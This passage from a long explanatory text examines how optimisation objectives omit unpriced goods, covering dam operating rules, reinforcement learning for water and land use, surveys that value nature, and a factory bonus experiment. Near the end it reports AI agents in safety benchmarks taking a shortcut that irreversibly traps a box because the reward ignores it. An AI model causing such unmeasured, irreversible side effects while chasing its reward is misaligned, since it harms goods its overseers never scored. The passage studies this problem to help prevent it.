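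A Pareto front covers only the objectives the modeller chose, so a rule can lie on it and still ruin something that none of them measures. Giuliani, Herman and colleagues (2014) acknowledge in *Many-objective reservoir policy identification and refinement to reduce policy inertia and myopia* that the search may also miss better rules. They used the method to compare a dam's existing operation with how it could perform if its operator considered more goods.

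### Conowingo Dam

The Conowingo Dam, on the lower Susquehanna River in the eastern United States, generates electricity. Its lake also supplies water to the cities of Baltimore and Chester, cools the Peach Bottom nuclear power plant and attracts boaters. Federal regulators set a minimum flow below the dam to protect fish.

Giuliani and colleagues first described how the operator was already running the dam. They assumed that it delivers water to the cities and the nuclear plant whenever the lake is high enough to reach their intakes, and otherwise maximises electricity revenue while respecting the minimum flow. The simulated releases closely followed those that a downstream gauge recorded in 1999, a dry year. This suggests that maximising revenue subject to a minimum flow fairly describes how at least one real dam is run, though it does not prove what the operator was thinking.

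In the simulation of 1999, the dam earns $79 million and the cities get all their water. Recreation scores zero because the lake is below 106.5 feet, the level needed for boating, on every weekend day of the summer season. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem predicts this for an omitted good, although the score overstates the harm if some people still go boating on a lower lake.

The nuclear plant gets only 85% of its cooling water, even though the model gives it priority. Its intake is at 103.5 feet, higher than either city's. The operator delivers water when the lake is above that level, but the objective doesn't reward keeping it there, so the plant's priority doesn't guarantee its supply.

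Giuliani and colleagues then searched for rules with six objectives: revenue, water for each of the two cities, cooling water, summer lake levels and shortfalls from the minimum flow. They generated 10,000 artificial years of weather and judged each rule by its worst results in a sample of 50. Of the 1,490 rules they found, 841 did better than the existing operation on revenue, cooling, recreation and the river at once. They recommended one of these.

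| Worst result in 50 artificial years | Existing operation | Recommended rule |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $39 million | $61 million |
| Cooling water delivered | 63% | 92% |
| Index of shortfalls in river flow (lower is better) | 0.106 | about 0.056 |
| Summer weekend days with enough water for boating | 0% | 7% |
| Water delivered to Baltimore | about 100% | at least 85% |
| Water delivered to Chester | about 100% | at least 90% |

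An operator who already maximises revenue could earn $22 million more under rules that also count other objectives, because the existing rule fits the historical record, while the search produced the new rules for a wide range of droughts. The new rules may also give the cities slightly less water, since both have other sources. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of a broader objective.

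Recreation is a clearer example of how a good can be in the objective and still receive very little. Some of the new rules keep the lake high enough for recreation on about 85% of summer weekend days by releasing almost no water when it is below 108 feet, but they earn much less. The recommended rule does so on only 7% of those days, because Giuliani and colleagues kept the operator's current priorities, which put recreation second.

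The new rules also treat the minimum flow as an objective, so they can fall short of it. The shortfall index squares each day's proportional shortfall, so one day at half the required flow counts as much as 25 days at 90% of it. The rules that score best on the index allow frequent small shortfalls to avoid large ones. Whether that is good for the fish depends on their biology, which the index does not include. Giuliani and colleagues also tested a proposal to treat the minimum flow as an absolute requirement, but the dam could not meet it in a drought and did worse than before on many of the objectives.

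### The Lower Volta

Before Ghana built the Akosombo Dam in 1965, the Lower Volta carried about 36 cubic metres of water per second in March and 5,100 in September and October. Afterwards it carried about 1,000 all year. *Quantifying the trade-offs in re-operating dams for the environment* (Owusu, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues, 2023) reports that clam fishing, creek fishing and floodplain farming provided three-quarters of local people's income in 1954 and collapsed after the dam was built. The country as a whole gained, because the dam at first produced over 70% of Ghana's electricity.

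The Volta clam often gets too much water, unlike the wetland in the reservoir example, which suffers from getting too little. The clam's larvae need a low flow of between 50 and 330 cubic metres per second from November to March. A dam that generates power steadily through the dry season releases far more than that, so setting a minimum flow would not help.

Owusu and colleagues therefore made the environmental flow an objective, which they measured as the share of days when the river's flow was within the recommended range. The other objectives were to generate electricity at Akosombo and the smaller Kpong Dam downstream, supply water for irrigation, and limit floods. Two constraints required Akosombo to generate at least 6 gigawatt-hours a day, to keep the grid stable, and to stay within its turbine capacity. Each simulation covered 29 years.

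They ran separate searches for three environmental flows. One was the clam's low flow. The other two, from earlier research, restore a flood of at least 2,300 or 3,000 cubic metres per second in September and October and keep the flow below 700 or 500 for the rest of the year. Akosombo has to reliably supply 4,415 gigawatt-hours a year, which is its firm energy requirement.

| Environmental flow | Most it can be met while Akosombo supplies its firm energy | Akosombo's annual output if the flow is met 80% of the time | Cut in firm energy |
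|---|---|---|---|
| Low flow for clams | 60% of the time | 3,903 GWh | 12% |
| Flood of 2,300 | 49% | about 3,000 GWh | 32% |
| Flood of 3,000 | 47% | about 2,711 GWh | 38% |

The power-first rules still provide some of the environmental flow, because for part of the year the best releases for power also suit the river. The clam flow is the cheapest because it restricts the operator for only five months of the year.

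The last two rows make the rules look better for the river than they are, because none of the rules on the front delivers the floods. Akosombo's turbines can take only 1,603 cubic metres per second, so any water above that produces no electricity, and people now live on the old floodplain. The best rules for the river meet these flows about 83% of the time, or ten months out of twelve, by getting the dry season right and omitting the flood entirely. This was the easiest way to score well on the environmental objective, which is itself a proxy. It counts days, so a rule can pass the 80% mark without ever flooding the creeks where people used to fish.

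Irrigation takes water from between the two dams, after it has passed through Akosombo's turbines but before it reaches Kpong's, so irrigation competes only with power generation at Kpong. The planned irrigation demand is only 38 cubic metres per second, but the rules that generate slightly more power at Kpong supply much less water for irrigation.

An earlier study simulated a few alternative ways of running Akosombo and found that they would cut power by 45% to 74%. The new compromises lose much less power, but they also achieve less, since they allow the wrong flow on one day in five and provide no floods. Ghana can more easily accept the loss now, because its power stations could supply almost twice its peak demand. Most of the alternative capacity burns fossil fuels, however, so a planner who chose a rule from this front to help the clams could increase carbon emissions, which are not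 among the four objectives.

Changes in climate could raise or lower the amount of energy lost by providing the clam flow. If inflow rose by 65%, meeting the clam flow 80% of the time would cut firm energy by only about 4%. If inflow fell by 45%, Akosombo could generate at most about 2,776 gigawatt-hours a year whatever the operator did, and low dry-season flows would be easy to provide.

### Who gets water first

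Including a good in the objective may not protect it if a dam's rules give it the lowest priority. Sunil, Singh and Molakala (2024), in *Adaptive (re)operations facilitate environmental flow maintenance downstream of multi-purpose reservoirs*, tested this for Nagarjuna Sagar, a large dam on the Krishna River in southern India. About 87% of the water people take from its reservoir goes to irrigation, and most of the rest to homes and industry.

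The researchers ran the same search twice. Both versions had four objectives: small shortages for farms and households, plenty of electricity, a reliable minimum flow in the river, and no unusually high flows downstream. In one version the dam released water for the river first, while in the other it followed the regional rule, which serves farms and households first, then power, and then the river. The search could adjust only how much water to release for power at each lake level.

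| Range across the rules found | River first | Farms and households first |
|---|---|---|
| Time when the river gets its minimum flow | 86–99% | 63–80% |
| Average annual shortage for farms and households (million m³) | 47–1,063 | 18–340 |
| Annual electricity (GWh) | 3,452–3,703 | 3,408–3,650 |

When the river had the lowest priority for water, no rule met the minimum flow more than 80% of the time, even though the flow was one of the objectives. One rule that gave the river first priority met it 99% of the time, with an average shortage of 47 million cubic metres, less than 1% of annual demand. Other rules that put the river first left shortages of about 13%, so giving it priority keeps shortages small only if the rule for power is well chosen.

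That rule generates no electricity until the reservoir holds 2,000 million cubic metres. This keeps the lake fuller, so each unit of water falls further and produces more power. The best rule for farms under the existing order releases water for power at any lake level and empties the reservoir earlier. With the inflows recorded from 1968 to 1983, the two rules produced nearly the same amount of electricity and almost identical average shortages.

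The averages don't show how much the two rules differ in a drought. In 1972, the driest of those years, farms and households would have been short of 2,253 million cubic metres under the river-first rule, more than a quarter of their annual demand, and 1,123 million under the other. Neither rule would have caused a shortage in a normal or wet year. A minimum flow for the river therefore takes little or no water from users in most years but a lot in the driest ones, when farmers can least do without it.

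The results also depend on how much water the river is assumed to need. Sunil and colleagues set the minimum at 30% of the average annual flow. When they raised it to 80%, the typical shortage under the river-first order rose from 709 to 2,402 million cubic metres. India's environment ministry uses a much lower standard, about a fifth of the original minimum over the year, and under that standard the typical shortage was 319 million. The model can't be used to decide which minimum is right, because it doesn't include fish. Meeting the minimum is also easier at this dam than at some others, because the main power station stands at the dam itself and water released for power also counts towards the river's minimum. A station fed by a long canal or tunnel would compete with the river for the same water.

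### Agents that learn to manage water and land

Some researchers have replaced the search for a formula with *reinforcement learning*, in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to earn a high numerical reward. The reward is the objective.

Osika, Rădulescu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Water Management*, built a test for multi-objective agents based on the Nile. Each month for 20 years, an agent decides what percentage of the water to release from four dams in Ethiopia, Sudan and Egypt. Its four objectives are to limit irrigation shortages in Egypt, limit them in Sudan, keep the lake behind Egypt's High Aswan Dam high enough, and generate electricity at the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam.

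These objectives reflect the dispute between the three governments. Two of them cover irrigation, but none covers the river's ecosystem. An agent could dry out a floodplain without lowering its score, unless that also affected crops, the lake at Aswan or Ethiopian power. Osika and colleagues did not measure the agents' effect on the ecosystem, so the benchmark cannot show whether they harmed it.

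Osika and colleagues compared three learning methods with evolutionary policy search by measuring how much of the range of possible trade-offs each method's solutions covered. The best learning method reached 68% of the evolutionary search's score, and the other two reached about 10% and 1%. The evolutionary search probably used more simulation. It tested 20,000 rules, and if each test covered the full 20 years, it simulated 24 times as many months as each learning method. They chose the amount of simulation based on when each method stopped improving. A higher score means better performance only on the four listed goods.

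*RL-Driven Sustainable Land-Use Allocation for the Lake Malawi Basin* (Yao, 2026) takes the opposite approach and gives ecosystems a price. It divides a 25-by-25-kilometre area of land and water on the lake's shore into small cells. A reinforcement learning agent converts land within a cell from one use to another, and its reward is the resulting increase in total value. The values per hectare come from a global synthesis of ecosystem valuations, scaled to match a study of a wetland in Malawi.

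| Type of land | Value ($ per hectare per year) | Can the agent change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wetland | 1,136 | No |
| Open water | 554 | No |
| Crops | 246, or 332 with regenerative farming | Yes |
| Built-up area | 295 | Yes |
| Trees | 238 | Yes |
| Rangeland | 184 | Yes |
| Bare ground | 0 | Yes |

Wetland has the highest price, but its protection comes from a constraint that stops the agent from altering existing wetland or creating more. Among the land types the agent can change, a hectare of buildings is worth more than a hectare of forest.

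Yao tested the reward with *ablations*, which are runs that remove or change one part of a system to find out what it does. When the reward consisted only of these values, with crops at $246, the agent spread buildings aggressively across the map. The values per hectare stay the same however much is built, so the reward gives the agent no incentive to stop. Constant prices could likewise send all of the reservoir's water to a single use.

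The next version also rewarded the agent for grouping trees, crops and buildings into larger blocks and for planting trees along the shore, and it penalised crops and buildings next to water. Buildings then formed clusters, and trees returned to the shoreline. Raising the estimated value of crops by 35%, from $246 to $332, to represent regenerative farming moved crops from second to first in value among the types the agent could choose. The agent then converted land mainly to crops.

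This evidence is suggestive rather than precise. Yao compared the maps by eye and used different training settings for the version without spatial rewards. Yao rated the two versions with spatial rewards as more ecologically realistic, but had chosen those rewards to produce the features that count as realistic. All the runs cover one stretch of shore.

The study also includes a constraint that can never take effect. Training is supposed to stop an episode if the agent reduces evapotranspiration, the water that soil and plants return to the air, by more than a given limit. Yao set the limit at 100%, and evapotranspiration cannot fall by more than that, so the constraint's shadow price is zero.

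The agent raised the total value by 8.50 points on average, less than the 12.95 points achieved by a simple program that always took the best next step. The agent also left more crops and buildings beside the water, even though its reward penalised harm to the shoreline. Yao suspects that this is because the agent could not observe where the water was.

### Why few dams follow the computed rules

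According to Giuliani and colleagues, dam operators generally refuse to base their daily decisions on optimisation models, especially models that include uncertainty. They prefer *rule curves*, which set a target lake level for each time of year. These are simple to follow, but they assume normal weather, and agencies rarely revise them. Sunil and colleagues note that rules that adjust releases to the state of the lake are not yet common in India, and that operators would need training to use them.

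Law and habit also limit which alternatives people consider. When the commission that oversees the Susquehanna convened the interested parties to improve Conowingo's management, the options they discussed mostly concerned whether water leaking through the dam's closed gates should count towards the minimum flow. Giuliani and colleagues scored the most promising of these options on all six objectives and found them almost indistinguishable from the existing operation. The large improvements came from changing the release rule, which nobody had proposed.

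Existing rules may harm the river more than the trade-off with electricity generation requires. *Designing Hydropower Flows to Balance Energy and Environmental Needs* (Pracheil, Chalishazar and colleagues, 2022) found that flow requirements at American hydropower dams are most often meant to protect fish, but that regulators and operators rarely plan them together with electricity generation. Its case studies identified changes that would increase revenue while improving fish growth, fish survival or the movement of sediment. Such gains are possible only where the current operation is not on the Pareto front.

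Some obstacles are mechanical. Many older and smaller plants lack the automatic controls needed to follow prices closely, so they cannot confine their surges to the few hours when electricity is most valuable. Long permits are another obstacle. American hydropower licences last 30 to 50 years, as Olivares notes, and they usually include the minimum flow, so a badly chosen minimum can remain in force for decades.

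## Surveys that put a value on unpriced goods

Olivares could calculate how much revenue a dam loses by maintaining a minimum flow, but not what the flow is worth. Yao's agent needed a price for every hectare of forest. Anyone who adds an unpriced good to an objective needs a value for it. Economists estimate that value either by studying what people do or by asking them what they would pay.

### Values inferred from behaviour

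The money people spend to enjoy a river is evidence of its value. In the *travel cost method*, an economist compares how often people visit from different distances. The cost of the journey works like an entrance fee, so how sharply visits fall with distance indicates how much people would pay to be there. Another method compares the prices of similar houses near the river and further away.

*Estimating the Economic Benefits* gives figures for recreation on the Poudre River in Colorado. Households in Fort Collins made a median of six trips a year and would make about a third fewer if the river carried half as much water. At $15 a visit, two lost trips come to $30 per household a year, or 60 cents for each 1% reduction in flow.

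People who never visit a distant river may still want it kept alive for their grandchildren, or be glad that it exists. Economists call this *non-use value* or *passive-use value*, the worth people place on a thing apart from any use they make of it. These people buy no tickets, make no journeys and live in houses whose prices the river doesn't affect, so an economist who looks only at behaviour will record a value of zero.

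### From votes to a price for water

In *contingent valuation*, interviewers describe a change, explain how it would happen and what it would cost each household, and ask people whether they would vote for it. Suppose 40,000 households live below a dam, and a plan would leave another 10 million cubic metres of water in the river each year. Interviewers present the plan to four randomly chosen groups and quote each group a different annual tax.

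| Tax per household | Share in favour |
|---|---|
| $10 | 60% |
| $30 | 40% |
| $60 | 25% |
| $120 | 10% |

Since 60% would pay $10 but only 40% would pay $30, about 20% of households value the plan at somewhere between the two. A cautious analyst counts them at $10. Treating the other groups in the same way gives an average of

0.20 × 10 + 0.15 × 30 + 0.15 × 60 + 0.10 × 120 = $27.50.

For 40,000 households, that is $1.1 million a year, or 11 cents per cubic metre. An optimiser's objective could then include a benefit of 11 cents for each cubic metre left in the river.

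*Market and Non-Market Values of Water Resources and Non-Market Values of Hydropower* (Loomis, 2014) gives market prices to compare with the invented river's 11 cents per cubic metre. Arizona farmers leased irrigation water for $33 to $68 per acre-foot, or about 3 to 6 cents per cubic metre, while households in Phoenix valued theirs at about 16 cents. At 11 cents, the water would be worth more left in the river than on an Arizona field, but less than in a Phoenix home. The 11 cents applies only to the 10 million cubic metres in the question, since people may value the next 10 million quite differently.

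A *choice experiment* values several features of a plan at once. *Colorado River Total Value Study* (Duffield, Neher and Patterson, 2016) used one for the US National Park Service to value changes below Glen Canyon Dam, which is upstream of the Grand Canyon. Each person chose twice between existing management at no cost and a plan with its own effects and price. One plan offered more river beaches and large trout but fewer humpback chub, an endangered native fish, for $40 a year over 20 years.

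The researchers assumed that people choose the option with the higher score, apart from some random variation, and estimated the weights that best explained the votes. In the national sample, each 1% increase in chub added 0.0130 to a plan's score, each 1% increase in sandbars added 0.0105, and each dollar of cost subtracted 0.00665. Dividing 0.0130 by 0.00665 gives $1.95, the annual cost that would cancel the benefit of 1% more chub. The same calculation gives $1.58 for sandbars.

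The government's preferred plan for the dam was expected to produce about 30.4% more sandbars and 4% more chub, gains valued at $55.80 per household. Duffield and his colleagues reduced this value by 30%, the share of people who had voted against a plan because they opposed any more taxes or government spending. That left about $39 per household, or $4.5 billion a year for the country. Turning these values into a price per unit of flow would also require a biological model of how many fish and sandbars each release produces, and any error in that model would add to the errors in the survey.

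### The Exxon Valdez survey

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef in Alaska and spilled 11 million gallons of oil into Prince William Sound. Most Americans would never visit the Sound, so any loss they suffered was mostly in non-use value. Economists had little experience of measuring it. Desvousges (2010) recalls in *Measuring nonuse damages using contingent valuation* that there had been only two nationally prominent contingent valuation studies of water quality, and neither dealt with a major marine spill.

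The State of Alaska, which was preparing to sue Exxon, paid for a new survey. Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, who describe the survey in *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (2003), spent 18 months developing the questionnaire. Interviewers then visited a random sample of American homes, and 75% of the eligible people they approached took part. The interviewers spent nearly half of each 40-minute interview explaining the damage and a plan to prevent a similar spill over the next ten years. Under the plan, two Coast Guard ships would escort every tanker through the Sound, and each household would pay a single extra tax to fund it.

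When the plan cost $10, 67% of respondents voted for it. Support fell to 52% at $30, 51% at $60 and 34% at $120. Everyone then answered a second question with a higher or lower amount, and the median value estimated from both answers was about $30. Multiplying this by the number of English-speaking households gave the survey's main estimate of $2.8 billion.

The median shows what tax a majority would accept, but a total should be based on the mean, which is higher because a few households would pay a lot. The cautious method used above for the town gives a mean of $53.60 and a total of $4.87 billion. Fitting a smooth curve to the answers gives a mean of $79.20 and a total of $7.19 billion, which is 2.6 times the total based on the median, although all three totals come from the same interviews.

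Carson and his colleagues chose the median partly because it was conservative. They also showed people no pictures of oiled birds and counted "not sure" as a vote against. When another organisation repeated the survey two years later, the results were almost identical. This is good evidence that the questionnaire produces stable answers, though people could give the same answer twice without being willing to pay. Exxon settled for $1 billion in damages and restitution, on top of the more than $2 billion it spent on response and restoration.

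### The Arrow–Solow panel

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which had to write rules for assessing damage from oil spills, asked a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow whether such surveys were reliable. In *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993) recommended interviewing a random sample, preferably in person, and asking people to vote on a specific tax. They thought people asked to name the most they would pay would find the question strange and might exaggerate to make a point. They also recommended that interviewers remind people of other things they could buy and of similar places that remain undamaged, and that researchers with a choice of methods use the one that gives the lower value.

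The panel would treat a survey as unreliable if many people refused to take part, or if their answers hardly changed with the amount of damage. It concluded that results from a survey without these problems could be "the starting point of a judicial process". An optimiser needs a more accurate number than a court does, because it treats the number as exact, while in court the other side can challenge it.

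The 2016 Glen Canyon survey is weak by the panel's standards because it went out by post and only 12% of the national sample replied. Duffield and his colleagues telephoned some of the nonrespondents, found that they were less likely than respondents to have visited a national park, and adjusted the results for this.

### Glen Canyon: who counts, and what they hear

An earlier survey asked American households what they would pay for gentler releases from the dam, to protect beaches, wildlife and cultural sites. It covered 2,550 households in the region where the dam's power is sold and 3,450 across the country. The National Academies' *Recreation and Nonuse Values* compares the 1995 results with the cost of the lost power.

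| Release plan | Power value lost | Gain in recreation | Non-use value, whole country | Non-use value, power region only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate fluctuations | 36.7 to 54.0 | 0.4 | 2,286.4 | 62.2 |
| Low fluctuations | 15.1 to 44.2 | 3.7 | 3,375.2 | 60.5 |
| Seasonally adjusted steady flow | 88.3 to 123.5 | 4.8 | 3,442.2 | 81.4 |

For steady flows, the non-use value to the whole country is about 30 times the loss in power and about 700 times the recreation gain detectable in visitor studies. If only households in the power region count, the benefits fall short of the cost by $2 million to $37 million a year. Which comparison is right depends on whose interests the objective should include, and a better questionnaire could not settle that.

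Even with a ratio of 30, a survey might be accurate enough to show that some change is worthwhile but still be useless for choosing between two similar changes, which is what an optimiser does. Moving from low fluctuations to steady flow adds $67 million in national non-use value and about $1 million in recreation, but costs another $73 million to $79 million in power. Steady flow is therefore slightly worse, by less than 0.4% of the non-use values in the comparison.

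Later research on the dam produced a value with the opposite sign. In *Non-Market Values for Alternative Operations of the Glen Canyon Dam*, Jenkins-Smith, Silva and colleagues (2014) pointed out that surveys usually record a value of zero for people who would reject a change even if it were free. Some of those people might pay to prevent the change, and nobody can opt out of how a dam is run. They also argued that respondents should hear about effects beyond the river, such as the consequences for rural communities or the effects of burning more fossil fuel.

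A national survey then let people choose between the existing operation of Glen Canyon Dam and the government's preferred plan, and asked what they would pay for their choice. *In search of an inclusive approach* (Jones, Berrens and colleagues, 2018) reports that the median household would pay a net $21.51 a year to keep the existing operation. *Estimating Non-Use Values for Alternative Operations of the Glen Canyon Dam* (CES&S, 2017), a set of slides by two members of the team, reports 3,017 interviews from August 2016 and results that are highly sensitive to which effects the questionnaire lists.

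Duffield's survey in the same year found that households would pay about $39 to adopt that plan. One figure is a mean and the other a median, but that difference cannot explain why one result supports the change and the other counts against it. The choices in Duffield's survey presented hydropower only as a reason for higher costs, while the other survey also described hydropower's effects on air quality and farming communities. Both lists of effects are defensible, so a planner has to decide which goods matter before any survey can value them.

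### Do the answers measure value?

In the best-known test of contingent valuation, Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to keep migratory birds from dying in oil-filled ponds. Some heard that the measures would save 2,000 birds, others 20,000 and others 200,000. Arrow and colleagues report that the average answer was as high for 2,000 birds as for the larger numbers. If a million households each offered $20, a bird would be worth $10,000 in the 2,000-bird version and $100 in the 200,000-bird version, so an optimiser that used the wrong figure would misvalue each bird by a factor of a hundred.

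Critics call this *insensitivity to scope*, and many of them think people are paying for the "warm glow" of having done something good, which is the same for any number of birds. Defenders blame the questionnaire's wording, which described 2,000 birds as much less than 1% of the population and 200,000 as about 2%, so both may have sounded negligible. The panel accepted that each additional bird might be worth less, but found it hard to see why the extra birds should be worth nothing when the first 2,000 were worth a fair amount.

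Other surveys have done better. In the Exxon Valdez survey, people who expected a future spill to be worse were willing to pay more, although they may also have differed in other ways. Duffield's national sample valued a 20% improvement in sandbars at $72 and a 40% improvement at $152. But the same sample valued 25% more large trout at minus $166, about the same as 25% fewer, and 50% more at close to zero. This pattern is hard to explain as a preference, and the researchers left trout out of their final model.

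Another concern is *hypothetical bias*, which means that people may overstate what they would pay when they don't have to pay it. In one experiment, researchers asked some people whether they would donate money to keep water in two Montana rivers where rare fish spawn, and asked others for an actual donation. More people agreed to the hypothetical donation, but those who agreed offered similar amounts in both groups. In a study of strawberries, survey answers overstated how many people would buy at each price by as much as 50%. Arrow and colleagues concluded that hypothetical questions tend to produce values that are too high, but saw no mechanical way to correct them.

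Carson and colleagues reply that a yes-or-no vote gives people no reason to lie, provided they believe that the result may influence the government and that everyone would have to pay. A person who thinks the plan is worth $60 does best to vote for it at any lower price and against it at any higher one. This deals with deliberate exaggeration, but it does not help if people want to please the interviewer or have never thought about what the plan is worth to them.

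Researchers must also choose whether to ask people what they would pay for a good or what they would accept to give it up. If the fishers already have a right to the marsh's water, its value to them is what they would accept to give it up. If the power company has the right, the water's value to the fishers is what they would pay to get it. Arrow and colleagues agree that compensation is the correct measure for damage already done, but they recommend asking about payment because people tend to demand unrealistic sums as compensation. Carson and his colleagues add that people find an offer to buy their share of a public good implausible, since they do not think it is theirs to sell.

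In theory, people would demand at least as much to give up a good as they would pay to get it, because their income limits only what they can pay. A large gap between the two amounts would weaken Coase's argument that free bargaining leads to the same outcome whichever side the law favours. If the fishers would pay $20 for the marsh but refuse $200 to give it up, and its water is worth $100 to the power company, the water stays with whoever owned it first, even if bargaining is free.

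### "Hopeless", or better than nothing

In *Contingent Valuation*, Hausman (2012) called the method hopeless, after doubting it for nearly 20 years. He argued that its old problems remained and that scope was probably the hardest to solve. In his view, people often have no settled preference about the goods in these surveys and are "essentially inventing their answers on the fly". He would therefore give the results no weight in public decisions and leave the matter to legislatures, or to trustees who work out what it would cost to restore the damage.

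Two essays in the same issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* took the other side, one by Carson and the other, *From Exxon to BP: Has Some Number Become Better than No Number?*, by Kling, Phaneuf and Zhao (2012). Lusk (2012), in *How reliable are surveys of public opinion and preference*, describes both as generally in favour of the method. Haab, Interis and colleagues (2013), in *From Hopeless to Curious*, objected that Hausman had reviewed the evidence selectively and argued that the debate was still open.

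Carson and his colleagues had already answered the proposal to rely on restoration. If an oil spill kills many animals and the ecosystem takes years to recover, the public loses something in the meantime. Trustees can provide extra habitat to make up for this, but to decide how much, they need some idea of what people lost. Leaving out non-use value altogether lets a company damage a wilderness and pay little or nothing.

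A legislature can accept Hausman's position and still protect the marsh by setting a floor. But if a planner rejects the survey and puts nothing in its place, the marsh's value will count as zero in the optimisation.

Surveying language models instead of households would be much cheaper, but it would not answer Hausman's objection. If people offer the same amount for 2,000 birds as for 200,000, a model that imitates them accurately will too, and a model with more consistent answers would no longer match what people would say. Matching the Exxon Valdez results would also prove little, because a model may have learned them from published papers. A fairer test would be to predict the result of a real referendum on a public good, as the Arrow–Solow panel proposed for surveys.

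### Refusing to name a price

Some people object to being asked what they would pay to protect a river or a species. They may believe that the river is sacred or that the species has a right to survive, and that money is the wrong way to value either. Loomis found only two studies of the economic value that Native Americans place on natural resources. The literature he reviewed recommended valuing only changes in their access to cultural and natural resources, rather than trying to measure the total value of those resources.

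In survey data, someone who votes against a tax because they think Prince William Sound is beyond price looks the same as someone who does not care about it. About 18% of people in the Exxon Valdez survey volunteered that the oil companies should pay, and they tended to vote against the plan. Adjusting statistically for these protests raised the median willingness to pay from $30 to $37. Richer people were also willing to pay more, so the method gives more weight to how much they value wild places.

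Economists usually reply that a decision puts a price on nature whether or not anyone states it. If officials choose low fluctuations at Glen Canyon because steady flow would cost another $73 million to $79 million in power, they have implicitly judged the additional benefit of steady flow to be worth less than that, or less than 80 cents per household across 100 million households. Stating the figure lets people see the judgement and dispute it.

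This is a good reason to calculate what protection costs, which the shadow price of a floor already shows, but a weaker reason to set the level of protection by survey. Parents who turn down a job abroad for their child's sake give up a known salary, but they need not have put a value on the child's happiness, and a higher offer might not have changed their minds. A community can likewise decide that a river must keep its fish, look at the cost and accept it, and express that decision as a floor.

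### How much error an allocation can bear

When a survey is used to choose between two plans, it is easy to calculate how large an error would change the decision. *Downstream* (National Academies, 1999) describes an Austrian study by Kosz that compared the best plan for a national park with the best plan for hydropower. The park would have matched the hydropower plan even if it were worth only 20% of what people said they would pay for it, so the survey could have overstated the park's value almost fivefold without changing the decision.

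An optimiser that divides water continuously has much less room for error. Suppose that, in the reservoir with 49 units, the weights on power and irrigation are right and a survey supplies the weight on the wetland. An underestimate always gives a better result than leaving the wetland out, but an overestimate does so only up to a factor of about 2.2. Beyond that point, the optimiser gives the wetland nearly 15 units, and true utility falls below the 46.96 it would achieve by ignoring the wetland.

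A survey has to meet a higher standard when the alternative is a floor. The right floor is 4 units. Setting it at 8 divides the water the same way as a survey value that is 48% too high, and setting it at 2 has the same effect as a value that is 31% too low. So if biologists know how much water the marsh needs to within a factor of two, a floor is safer than a survey that could be wrong by more than about a third to a half. The three totals from the Exxon Valdez interviews differ by more than that, even if people meant what they said.

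These limits depend on the smooth returns in the example. If the fish die below 3 units, the survey has to be even more accurate. If the amount of water varies greatly from year to year, a fixed floor loses some of its advantage, and a rough value may work better. Where surveys give conflicting results on whether people want the change at all, as at Glen Canyon, neither provides a usable weight, and a floor needs some other justification.

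## Controlled experiments with workers and AI agents

Unlike a survey, an experiment can change what a worker or AI agent is rewarded for and measure the effect on other outcomes. The result depends greatly on whether the instructions leave out the unpriced good, the instructions protect it with a stated rule, or the reward gives it some weight.

### Factory workers with a bonus for quantity

The best evidence about people comes from five factories in Fujian, China. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) tested Holmstrom and Milgrom's prediction that a bonus for measured work draws effort away from unmeasured work. They chose simple jobs, such as packing wall clocks and wedging components into clock modules. The factories recorded how much each worker produced, but they inspected at most 5% of the items and kept no record of who had made them, so managers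 could hardly ever trace a defect to the person responsible.

The experiment covered 126 workers in nine sessions, which typically lasted three days. Nothing changed on the first day, and each worker then spent one day with a bonus and one without, in random order. The bonus paid for every unit above an hourly target, which was on average 24% higher than the workers' usual output. On the day without a bonus, workers got only a letter encouraging them to work hard. Inspectors secretly checked every item and noted who had made it.

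Output rose by about 26% with the bonus and 9% with the letter alone. The average defect rate, the share of possible mistakes that workers made, was 0.9% on the first day, 1.2% with the letter and 1.6% with the bonus. After allowing for differences between workers, Hong and colleagues estimate that the bonus raised the defect rate by 72% compared with the letter. This percentage needs some caution because a quarter of the hourly records contained no defects, so the researchers had to add a tiny number to every record before taking logarithms. They report that the size of this number makes no difference and that the raw defect rates lead to the same conclusion.

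Quality fell but stayed well above its minimum. Most of the work was free of mistakes even though the workers had no reason to think anyone was checking, and output rose even after subtracting the defects. The paper's model assumes that people put some effort into unrewarded work, out of concern for their employer or because idleness is boring. An optimiser in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model has no such motives. The factories may still have lost money if a faulty alarm costs more than an extra good one earns, which the experiment did not examine.

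The bonus mainly affected workers who normally earned a flat hourly wage. It raised their output by 29 percentage points more than the letter did, and their defect rate by 97%. Workers who normally earned a piece rate produced only about 4 points more, with no significant change in defects, perhaps because they were already working close to their limit. The journal version, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018), also reports a significant loss of quality only for flat-wage workers. However, the factories had chosen their own pay systems, so the comparison between the two groups is weaker evidence than the random switch between bonus and letter. The results for a one-day bonus are also little evidence of what workers would do after a year.

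Workers seem less likely to neglect unrewarded work when others can see it. An earlier experiment with a quantity bonus in one of the same factories found no loss of quality in jobs where managers could observe quality. Hong and colleagues also cite a journal that paid its referees to meet a deadline. The referees' recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, were as good as before, but their anonymous reports to authors became slightly shorter.

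### Rewards that omit side effects

Early experiments with AI agents left the unpriced good out of the reward altogether. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) is a set of small puzzles for reinforcement learning agents. In one, a box stands between the agent and its goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently, while a slightly longer route leaves it movable. The agent's reward depends only on how many steps it takes and whether it reaches the goal. A separate score, hidden from the agent, also subtracts points for a stuck box. Both learning programs in the study took the shorter route.

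Wainwright and Eckersley's *SafeLife* (2019) poses the same problem on larger boards, where patterns of cells grow, move and die by the rules of Conway's Game of Life. An agent earns points for building or removing certain patterns. The researchers measure side effects by comparing the remaining patterns with those that would have existed if the agent had done nothing.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) used SafeLife to test *attainable utility preservation*, which penalises an agent for changing what it would be able to achieve. The agent has a second goal, generated at random, that has nothing to do with its task. If R is the task reward and Q is the score the agent could expect on the random goal from then on, its reward for taking action a in state s becomes

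R(s, a) − λ|Q(s, a) − Q(s, wait)|.

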